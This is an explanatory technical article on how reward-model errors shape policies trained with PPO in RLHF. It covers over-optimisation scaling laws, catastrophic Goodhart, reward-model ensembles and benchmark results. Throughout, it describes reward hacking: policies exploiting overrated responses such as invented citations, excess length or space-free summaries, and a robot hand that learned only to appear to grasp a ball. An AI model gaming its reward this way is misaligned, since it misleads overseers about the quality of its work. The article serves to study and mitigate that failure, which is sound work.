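# Reward-model fidelity in PPO alignment: critiques, token-level supervision and their effect on the trained policy

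## What does a reward model do in PPO training, and what makes it faithful?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's comparisons of its responses. It suits tasks where nobody can write a formula for a good answer but most people can pick the better of two. A training run can produce a million responses, too many for people to read, so developers first train a second model, the reward model, to predict which responses people would prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its responses get higher scores from the reward model. The classic version of RLHF makes these adjustments with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT.

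Researchers call the language model being trained the policy because it assigns probabilities to possible responses. During PPO, the reward model scores the policy's responses in place of a person. If it overrates long answers or confident falsehoods, the policy drifts towards producing them. Two repairs have attracted particular attention. One has the reward model write a critique of a response before scoring it. The other trains it to score individual tokens (words and word fragments) instead of whole responses. Which errors either repair can fix depends on how PPO uses the score.

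### From comparisons to a score

To train InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*) hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Each ranking yields from six pairs (for four responses) to 36 (for nine). Each pair has a chosen response, y⁺, and a rejected one, y⁻. The contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so the labels are noisy.

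Getting from pairs to a numerical score takes an assumption about how preferences arise. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response y to a prompt x a hidden score r(x, y), and makes the probability that a person prefers one response depend only on the gap between the two scores:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising, over all the pairs, the loss

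−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

If the reward model scores the chosen response 2.4 and the rejected one 1.4, the gap of 1.0 gives a predicted probability of 73% that the chosen response is preferred, and the loss is 0.31. With no gap, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. With a gap of 1.0 in the wrong direction, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Each training step pushes the two scores apart with a force equal to one minus the predicted probability, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the last. Training therefore pushes hardest on pairs whose scores contradict the label, including pairs that the labeller got wrong.

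The reward model's training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that pairwise data can identify only differences in reward. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a given prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so if a poem scores 3 and a proof written for another prompt scores 1, that doesn't show the poem is better. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

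The usual scalar reward model is a language model with a small output layer that gives one number for a whole response in a single pass. In the standard design, described in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this layer reads the model's internal state at the last token, normally a special marker that ends the response. The layer can produce a number at any other token, but that number means very little. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) lists these numbers for one summary of a Reddit post. They start at −4.87, stay below zero for nearly the whole summary, and reach 0.65 at the end marker, the only position the loss had trained.

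### The PPO loop

PPO training starts from a model already fine-tuned on human demonstrations. One copy becomes the policy, and another stays frozen as the reference policy. PPO also uses the reward model and a fourth network, the value model, which predicts future reward from a partial response.

Each round begins with the policy writing responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each finished response. Every token also incurs a penalty, proportional to the log of the ratio between the probability that the policy gave the token and the probability that the reference policy gives it. Averaged over the policy's responses, the sum of these log ratios is the KL divergence, a measure (in nats) of how far the policy's response distribution has moved from the reference policy's. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, write out the reward that common open-source implementations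 give to token h of a response of H tokens:

reward at h = −β log(π(yₕ)/π_ref(yₕ)), plus r(x, y) if h = H

Both probabilities are conditional on the prompt and the earlier tokens, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the example below, the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the response is "It is Canberra.", which is five tokens including the end marker. The probabilities, score and value predictions are invented, but β = 0.05 and the other settings are those of Huang and colleagues.

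| Token | Policy probability | Reference probability | KL term | Learned reward | Total reward | Value before token | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.009 | 0 | −0.009 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Canberra | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.035 | 0 | −0.035 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| . | 0.70 | 0.90 | +0.013 | 0 | +0.013 | 1.40 | 0.11 |
| end marker | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 0.10 |

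The reward vector is the sixth column: (−0.009, 0, −0.035, 0.013, 1.50). Everything the reward model contributes sits in the last entry. (The full stop earns a small bonus because the policy rates it less likely than the reference policy does. Single tokens can go either way; the average cannot be negative.)

The last two columns show how PPO spreads that one number backwards. An advantage estimates how much better things turned out, from a given token on, than the value model had predicted. PPO first computes a surprise for each token,

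δₜ = rewardₜ + γV(next) − V(now)

where V is the value model's prediction, and then adds up the present surprise and all later ones with shrinking weights:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The predicted reward rises most at "Canberra", from 0.80 to 1.40. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, the two words before it receive almost as much credit, even though they could just as well have begun a wrong answer. The full stop after it receives little.

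The weights shrink quickly, so over the 53 tokens that Huang and colleagues allowed for a summary, a surprise at the end reaches the first token at 7% of its strength, and over 100 tokens at less than 1%. In a long answer, the early tokens' credit therefore comes almost entirely from the value model's running predictions. Developers usually start the value model as a copy of the reward model, and Huang and colleagues observe that after training it looks like a reward model for single tokens. But it learns by predicting the same final score, minus the penalties, so if the reward model scores a response too high, the value model learns to predict the inflated score.

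Tokens with positive advantage should become more likely and those with negative advantage less. The danger is a step so large that the advantages, computed for the old policy, no longer apply. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, deal with it by clipping. Let ρₜ be the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. PPO maximises the average of

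min(ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aₜ)

With ε = 0.2, if "Canberra" starts at a probability of 0.80, raising it above 0.96 no longer increases the objective. Schulman and colleagues tested this clipping on seven simulated robot-control tasks, where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without clipping or any other restraint.

Clipping limits each update relative to the latest policy, so it cannot stop a slow drift over thousands of updates. Huang and colleagues made four passes over each batch of 512 responses, then sampled a new batch from the updated policy, and repeated this until they had used a million responses. The KL penalty can stop the drift because it is always measured from the frozen reference policy. Ouyang and colleagues added it to counter over-optimisation, the stage of training at which the learned score still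 rises while true quality falls.

### Other optimisers, and the benchmarks

Much of the evidence on better reward models comes from methods other than PPO. Best-of-N samples N responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without training the policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the collected preference pairs without a separate reward model, using the Bradley-Terry loss with β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) in place of the score. Online DPO applies the same loss to new pairs sampled from the current policy and labelled by a reward model or another judge.

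REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several responses per prompt and computes each response's advantage as its reward minus the average reward of the others. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) subtracts the whole group's average reward from each reward, usually divides by the group's standard deviation, and keeps PPO's clipping. Neither needs a value model. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of reward models, describes GRPO as also needing no reward model, but this is true only when a rule supplies the reward, for example by checking the final answer to a sum.

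The method an experiment used matters because best-of-N and the standard form of online DPO use only the order of the reward model's scores, while PPO and RLOO are also sensitive to their size. In best-of-N, the policy also never changes, so the responses come from the same distribution however many samples the reward model ranks.

Of the four benchmarks that recur in this literature, only RewardBench tests reward models directly. It consists of pairs of responses in chat, safety and reasoning, where the better response is known, and measures the share that a reward model ranks correctly. The other three test the policy. AlpacaEval 2 reports how often a GPT-4 judge prefers the policy's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo on 805 instructions, often with a correction for length. Arena-Hard makes a similar comparison with an older GPT-4 on 500 difficult prompts from users of a public chatbot-comparison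 site. In MT-Bench, a GPT-4 judge gives answers to 80 two-turn questions a score out of ten. All three depend on a language model's judgments. The pairwise version of the MT-Bench judging prompt, which Lambert reproduces, instructs the judge to ignore the length and order of the answers, but these may still influence it.

### Four senses of fidelity

A reward model can be faithful to human judgement in one respect but not in another, and people who call a reward model "better" often do not specify which respect they mean.

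Ranking fixed pairs correctly is the easiest kind of faithfulness to measure. Static accuracy is the share of pairs in a fixed test set on which the reward model prefers the response labelled better. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.4% for labellers whose judgements were in the training data and 69.6% for other labellers. These figures are probably not close to the ceiling, even though two labellers agreed only 72.6% of the time. If labellers err independently and all pairs are equally hard, that rate of agreement implies that a perfect model of the majority view would match a single label about 84% of the time. Accuracy also depends heavily on the choice of pairs. The smallest reward model of Huang and colleagues, with about a billion parameters, averaged 62.8% but scored 50.8% on one batch of human labels and 77.1% on another.

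PPO needs the reward model to rank the current policy's own outputs correctly, but most of those outputs are written after the reward model's training pairs were collected. For InstructGPT, most of the comparisons came from policies with only supervised training, and some came from PPO policies. As PPO raises the score, the responses move away from those the labellers compared. In two of the runs by Huang and colleagues, the policy ended up writing summaries with no spaces between the words, yet those runs still got higher total reward. A fixed test set will not reveal this kind of failure unless it already contains such responses.

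A reward model's scores must also differ enough between responses for the policy to learn from them. A model that scores two responses 1.02 and 1.00 ranks them the same way as one that scores them 3 and 1, so both have the same static accuracy on that pair, but their effects on PPO differ greatly. A gap of 0.02 is smaller than the total KL penalty on the five-token answer above, so at the same β the pull back to the reference policy can outweigh the pull towards the better response. The usual measure of this spread is reward variance, the variance of the scores across the policy's responses to one prompt.

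In the last sense, a faithful reward model identifies which parts of a response are good or bad. If an answer contains nine sound sentences and one invented date, a reward model could lower its score by exactly the right amount without showing that the date is the problem.

Critiques and token-level supervision address different weaknesses of the scalar reward model. The scalar model judges a response in one pass, so everything it has computed about facts, reasoning and tone must fit in a single internal state at the end marker (4,096 numbers for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, according to Liu and colleagues). The output layer then computes the score as a weighted sum of those numbers. If a response claims that 17 × 24 is 418, the model can't write out the multiplication to check it, but a critique can include that working. A critique-augmented reward model computes a numeric score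 from the response and a written critique of it, while a generative reward model writes its verdict or score as text, with or without reasoning first. If critiques help, the reward model should rank responses more accurately. Ordinary PPO still assigns the score to the last token, even when the critique has identified the faulty sentence.

Token-level supervision addresses the other weakness, that a single number scores hundreds of tokens. Zhong and colleagues see a mismatch between PPO, which was designed for problems with a reward at every step, and RLHF, where the learned reward is zero at every step but one. With a separate reward for each token, the invented date can receive its own negative reward, and PPO relies less on the value model to find it. This helps only if the reward model can identify the date as invented.

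## How do reward-model errors make the trained policy worse?

PPO raises the average score of the policy's responses and penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy. For a given reward model and penalty strength, one policy best balances the two. Its formula shows how one rare scoring mistake can determine most of the policy's responses.

### One overrated response

For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is

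E_π[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

where E_π means the average over the policy's responses. Now define a particular policy,

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. A few lines of algebra turn the objective into β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*). The first part is the same for every policy. The second is never above zero and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. It multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, and researchers therefore call it exponential tilting. A real PPO run only approaches π*, since it takes a finite number of steps on noisy estimates.

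Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a vague answer, a correct one, and a fluent one that cites an invented study. The reward model assigns the first two their true rewards but assigns the third 5 instead of −2.

| | Reference policy | True reward | Proxy reward | Optimum at β = 5 | Optimum at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague answer | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Correct answer | 0.39 | 1 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
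| Invented study | 0.01 | −2 | 5 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| *Average proxy reward* | 0.44 | | | 0.55 | 2.70 |
| *Average true reward* | 0.37 | | | 0.38 | −0.61 |

On a test set of distinct response pairs sampled from the reference policy, the reward model would rank about 96% correctly, because the invented study appears in only 4% of them. But at β = 1, its score of 5 multiplies the invented study's probability by e⁵, about 148, before normalization, while the correct answer's is multiplied by 2.7. The invented study then has 47% of the probability, and average true reward falls from 0.37 to −0.61 while average proxy reward rises sixfold. The reward model ranks only 21% of pairs sampled from the new policy correctly.

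At a penalty strength of β = 5, the factors shrink to 2.7 and 1.2, and true reward rises slightly to 0.38. No other penalty strength gives a noticeably higher true reward. With a reward model that lacked the error, true reward would have reached 0.64 at β = 1, so the strong penalty avoids the harm mostly by preventing the policy from learning much.

Both the size and the direction of the error matter. If the reward model gave the response with the invented study 1.5 instead of 5, it would still rank that response first, and its accuracy on the test pairs would still be 96%. But at β = 1 the policy would give that response less than 3% of the probability, and true reward would rise to 0.57. Best-of-N gives the same result with either score because it uses only the order of the scores. True reward climbs to 0.78 at N = 6, then falls as the invented study turns up in more batches, and is below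 the reference policy's 0.37 from N = 24 onwards.

The same mechanism applies to real prompts, which have far more than three possible responses. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that superficial features such as length or a deferential tone dominate the score once the policy produces responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. They attribute this to the reward model compressing truthfulness, tone and safety into one number, so that a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score. Under the formula for π*, two responses with equal scores keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy. If the reference policy writes the fabricated argument more often than the valid proof, the trained policy will too.

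### The gold-model experiment

Tracking a policy's true quality during training requires judging its responses at every stage, which is expensive with people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as their gold evaluator. They scored pairs of the policy's responses with it and always labelled the higher-scoring response as preferred. They kept a tenth of the 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, with best-of-N and with PPO, and evaluated the results with the gold evaluator.

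Under both methods, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell as optimisation went on. One best-of-N experiment used a proxy with 12 million parameters and the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten samples was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado full of sharp debris, and it scored 0.90 on the proxy but −0.34 on the gold evaluator. The best of 30,000 was about potholes. It had the highest proxy score, 0.95, and its gold score of 0.55 was also higher than the sponge's. The gold evaluator is therefore sometimes wrong too, but this kind of experiment treats its scores as correct.

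Single prompts are erratic like this, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. With gold scores shifted so that the starting policy averages zero, Gao and colleagues fitted

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α_bon − β_bon·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α_RL − β_RL·log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the penalty strength β in the formula for π*. Roughly, α sets how fast true quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce that gain.

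The gold score peaks at the distance d where its slope is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is α_bon − 2β_bon·d, so the peak is at d = α_bon/(2β_bon) and has height α_bon²/(4β_bon). The gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α_RL − β_RL·log d − β_RL, so the peak is at d = exp(α_RL/β_RL − 1) and its height is β_RL times that distance. The gain falls back to zero at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance.

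With the invented values α_RL = 0.5 and β_RL = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 0.90 when d = exp(1.5) = 4.48, which is a KL divergence of 20 nats. Beyond 148 nats, the policy is worse than when it started. Lowering β_RL by a fifth, to 0.16, moves the peak out to 70 nats and raises it to 1.34. Small changes in β_RL therefore matter a lot. Gao and colleagues found that β_RL fell smoothly as the proxy reward models grew, while α_RL could be held constant across all of them.

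The researchers chose the form of the best-of-N curve from data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and the curve then correctly predicted the results of an experiment up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The form for reinforcement learning is less reliable. Its slope is infinite at zero, so it can't hold very near the starting policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality, but that a quadratic in d fits about as well. The rise and fall in quality seem much better established than the exact shape of the curve. They also occur under DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit, and correcting for length in the training objective did not prevent them.

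PPO moved much further from the starting policy, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-N did for the same improvement. Best-of-N searches close to the starting policy, and its KL divergence grows only as log N − (N−1)/N, while each PPO step modifies the policy produced by the previous step. A KL divergence of 10 nats is therefore extreme for best-of-N but modest for PPO. The two methods look more alike when optimisation is measured by proxy score instead of KL divergence. PPO starts with a wider gap between proxy and gold scores but eventually reaches a higher gold score.

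More preference data helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Going through 2,000 comparisons four times barely lowered the test loss (from 0.686 to 0.684, where guessing gives 0.693), while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. A larger policy didn't exploit the reward model any faster. When Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the larger one started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

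Gao and colleagues ran PPO without a KL penalty in most experiments, then varied the penalty's strength. Surprisingly, at a given KL divergence, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores but the same gold scores. The penalty affected true quality only by halting the policy sooner, as ending the run early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

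### How much improvement the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of those responses suitable. Developers have M comparisons to learn from, and the policy may move at most K nats from the reference policy. Aouad and colleagues prove that the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

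σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The second term in the brackets comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt, and the comparisons carry no information about any others. The best of n draws from a normal distribution beats the average by roughly σ√(2 log n), so even a policy that always found the best response in the data could gain no more than roughly this amount with n = 2pM. The first term applies however good the data are, because a policy within K nats of the reference policy can't concentrate on very rare responses. Aouad and colleagues show that well-chosen comparisons get within a constant factor of the limit, even when the labels are noisy.

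For instance, with σ = 1 and p = 0.01, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.3, and moving more than 5.3 nats from the reference policy can't raise that limit. With 100,000 comparisons, the limit is a fifth higher, at 3.9, and moving more than 7.6 nats away can't raise it.

To test the formula, they scaled up the design of Gao and colleagues. The gold evaluator was a 70-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3.3, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with 300 comparisons per prompt, and enlarged the dataset by adding new prompts. Then they sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-N reached at any N. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak across ten dataset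 sizes, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M.

A line in plain log M explained 99.0%, which is practically the same, and it fit slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, statistical tests favoured the square root. Returns diminish steeply under both fits, so the choice between them hardly matters in practice. On the fitted square-root curve, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds about four fifths as much as going from 600 to 6,000, but requires labelling fifty times as many additional comparisons.

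This law describes the best achievable result, not the fall beyond the peak. The proof that the limit is attainable uses as its proxy the best possible estimate of each response's true reward given the comparisons. Raising the average of that estimate can't lower true reward on average, but raising a trained network's average score can. Each point in the experiment is also a peak that one can locate only with the gold evaluator. Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-N and tilting, which reweights the 8,192 sampled responses by the formula for π*, and they leave policy training to future work. PPO can move towards responses that would never appear among 8,192 samples from the reference policy, so it may well find errors that this experiment could not.

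### When a KL penalty fails

Random noise in the scores does not necessarily make true quality fall. Gao and colleagues analyze the case where the proxy reward is the sum of the true reward and independent noise, both normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, true reward rises by half a point on average for each extra point of proxy reward, so it grows more slowly than the proxy but never falls.

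Noise with a different distribution could behave differently, but Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to features that correlate with quality only in the training pairs. For example, if the longer answer is always the better one in those pairs, the reward model learns to favour length, and the policy learns to write answers that are too long. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments with InstructGPT.

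A KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy among responses that resemble the training pairs. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found that its reliability depends on how quickly extreme proxy rewards become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the reference policy's proxy rewards have a heavy tail, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

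Suppose the reference policy produces a response scoring above t with probability 1/t³. Raising the probability of scores above 100 from one in a million to 5% increases the average score by more than 5 and gives a KL divergence from the reference policy of about 0.49 nats. Raising the probability of scores above 10,000 to 0.05% also increases the average by more than 5, but the KL divergence is only 0.01 nats. With an exponential tail, where the probability of a score above t is e⁻ᵗ, the same two changes would give KL divergences of 4.8 and 5.0 nats, so favoring more extreme scores would not reduce the divergence.

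If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy has almost the same true reward. The proxy reward can then rise sharply while the responses get no better on average. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the formula for π*, Z becomes infinite at every penalty strength, so there is no optimum.

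Their measurements suggest that current reward models aren't like this. They used open reward models of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The score distributions mostly looked close to normal, although one for random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the 7-billion-parameter model would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses. But it was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. A more powerful search might do better, and two reward models are a small sample. The theorem also shows only that bad policies exist, and whether PPO would find one depends on how training unfolds.

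Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty towards zero makes the optimal policy's true reward grow without limit. But Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall. If their reward models had light tails, as those that Kwa and colleagues measured seem to, the most likely explanation is that the errors were not independent of true quality but concentrated on responses that are bad in some way the reward model rewards. The invented study is an example of such an error, since the overrated response is the worst of the three, and it can do damage without a heavy tail.

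Even an unbiased reward model can fail in this way. Kwa and colleagues imagine a case where true rewards are normally distributed around zero, and the reward model's errors average zero at every level of quality but occur only where the true reward is between −1 and 1. Selecting for extremely high proxy rewards then picks out mediocre responses with large positive errors, because excellent responses are even rarer.

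Capping the reward would rule out the heavy-tailed failure. This is harmless when extreme rewards are errors, but it distorts the goal when they are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent with capped rewards, which would have no incentive to consider huge gains or losses.

### Ensembles of reward models

Combining reward models should help if they make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxy reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They tried combining the scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose five reward models give the invented study 5, −1, −2, −2 and −3. The average is −0.6, the lowest is −3, and the variance rule with a multiple of 0.5 gives −4.7. Any of these would put the invented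 study below the vague answer, so the policy would learn to avoid it. The average is the least safe of the three, because one sufficiently inflated score can still raise it.

Coste and colleagues repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with open models, using a 7-billion-parameter gold evaluator, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, and proxies of between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They tested proxies trained on clean labels and on labels with a quarter flipped to imitate disagreement between people. In best-of-N sampling with N up to 12,500, ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single proxy. Ensembles that used the lowest score or penalised variance showed no over-optimisation, but those that used the plain average still over-optimised when labels were noisy.

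Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it. With a small penalty of 0.01, they prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent it, which made the final policy much worse. A KL penalty therefore seems more useful when combined with a better reward signal than when used as the only safeguard.

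In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found that reward models with similar accuracy often choose different responses as the best. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 had nearly the same accuracy on held-out pairs. At 770 million parameters, for example, their accuracy on summaries averaged 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, their choices differed more than half the time. As PPO trained a policy against one of the reward models, the reward models' rankings of the policy's responses diverged further, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

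Ensembles work because of this disagreement, and pretraining the reward models separately produced more of it. Ensembles of five separately pretrained reward models did better than ensembles that shared one pretrained model, and both did better than single reward models. Coste and colleagues used the weaker kind of ensemble, with five proxies that shared a pretrained model.

However, the reward models in even the better ensembles shared some errors. Summarisation policies trained for factual accuracy wrote too little, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. If all five reward models give the invented study a 5, the average and lowest scores are both 5 and the variance is zero, so none of these measures reveals the error.

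Coste and colleagues found that ensembles practically eliminated the problem, probably in part because of their gold evaluator. Their proxies learned from its labels, so any bias it had did not count as an error in the experiment. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human preferences for two of their three tasks. They scored the responses with a larger reward model and a separate language model, and also checked them for known kinds of bad behaviour.

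Comparisons don't fix the zero point of a prompt's scores, so the lowest score in an ensemble is meaningless unless its members share a zero point. Averaging the scores hides this problem. To address it, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of each pair's two scores towards zero.

Pretraining five models to get a better reward signal takes a lot of compute, and much of the later work has looked for methods that need less. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several attempts. Some ensembles share one network and differ only in the output layer. Others use LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to a frozen network. In one comparison, these were more effective against reward hacking than separate output layers. Another method averages the weights of several reward models into one, which takes no more compute to run than an ordinary reward model.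 Mixture-of-experts reward models send each response to specialised parts of the network, but they usually take longer to run. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) aims to estimate the uncertainty of a single trained reward model without an ensemble.

Adapter ensembles and weight averaging save compute, but Eisenstein and colleagues note that the studies of these methods that followed their own work varied only the fine-tuning. The reward models in each study start from the same pretrained network and are likely to share its errors. The ensembles that Eisenstein and colleagues built with more compute were best at reducing those errors.

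### Stopping early and collecting fresh labels

Stopping a run at the right moment would leave the policy at its best, but the proxy score doesn't show when that is, so developers need an independent measure of quality. Eisenstein and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate parts of the preference data, optimised the policy against one and checked the results with the other. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. Because both reward models were built on the same pretraining data, they may have shared some errors, in which case the gap between the proxy score and true quality was wider than the measured one.

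As a rough rule from the law of Aouad and colleagues, the best KL budget for optimizing against the reward model grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times the data justifies only about 2.3 more nats. But that budget is for best-of-N sampling. PPO uses much more KL divergence for the same improvement, so a PPO run would need its own calibration.

Even stopping training at the best time achieves only the peak true reward, which may be low. In the three-response example, a developer who could see true reward and chose the best β would still get only 0.38. To do better, the developer has to correct the reward model's score for the invented study.

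Fresh labels can correct a reward model's error. The invented study appears in 4% of distinct pairs sampled from the reference policy, but in 79% of those sampled from the policy trained at β = 1. Labellers comparing new responses from the trained policy would therefore see it often, and a reward model retrained on their labels should stop rewarding it. The policy may then exploit a different error, so developers who use this method repeat it.

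Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve implies for such a cycle. If the policy covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the gold score at the end is k·(d/k)(α_RL − β_RL·log(d/k)), which simplifies to

d(α_RL − β_RL·log d + β_RL·log k)

The gain from retraining is therefore β_RL·d·log k. With the invented constants from before, four stages would raise the gold score at d = 4.48 from 0.90 to 2.14. Retraining helps most when β_RL is large, which means the reward model was easiest to exploit. It does not reduce the independent noise that lowers α_RL.

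These figures were derived, and Gao and colleagues did not run the experiment. They assumed that the constants stay the same across stages and that the distances can be summed, and they expect the formula to break down when the stages become very short. Taken literally, the formula implies that gains would grow without limit as retraining continued.

New labels also depend on people noticing what is wrong. Gao and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, learned to appear to grasp a ball. If labellers don't check the invented study either, every new round of comparisons will confirm the reward model's mistake.

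## Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Developers usually choose reward models by static accuracy, because scoring a reward model on a benchmark takes minutes, while testing its effect on a policy takes a whole training run. In experiments, reward models that get most comparisons wrong do train bad policies, but among reasonably accurate ones, static accuracy is a poor guide to which will work best with PPO. Even a highly accurate reward model can ruin a policy, as the 96%-accurate one in the previous section did by overrating a single response.

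### Seventeen reward models, one starting policy

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench, and ran PPO with 17 reward models to see whether its scores predicted the PPO results. Its 1,865 prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". For most prompts, the reward model must score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing gets 25% instead of the original's 50%. Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

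All 17 PPO runs started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model with only supervised training, and used a KL penalty of 0.05. Each policy was measured by its average score on nine tasks. The starting policy scored 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3. Malik and colleagues also used each reward model to pick the best of 16 responses from the starting policy.

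| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 score | PPO policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu 3, with training prompts like those used in PPO | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three of the same kind, trained on flipped preferences | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu 3, trained only on prompts from another dataset | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
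| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

(The best-of-16 and PPO scores average different tasks, so they are comparable only within a column.)

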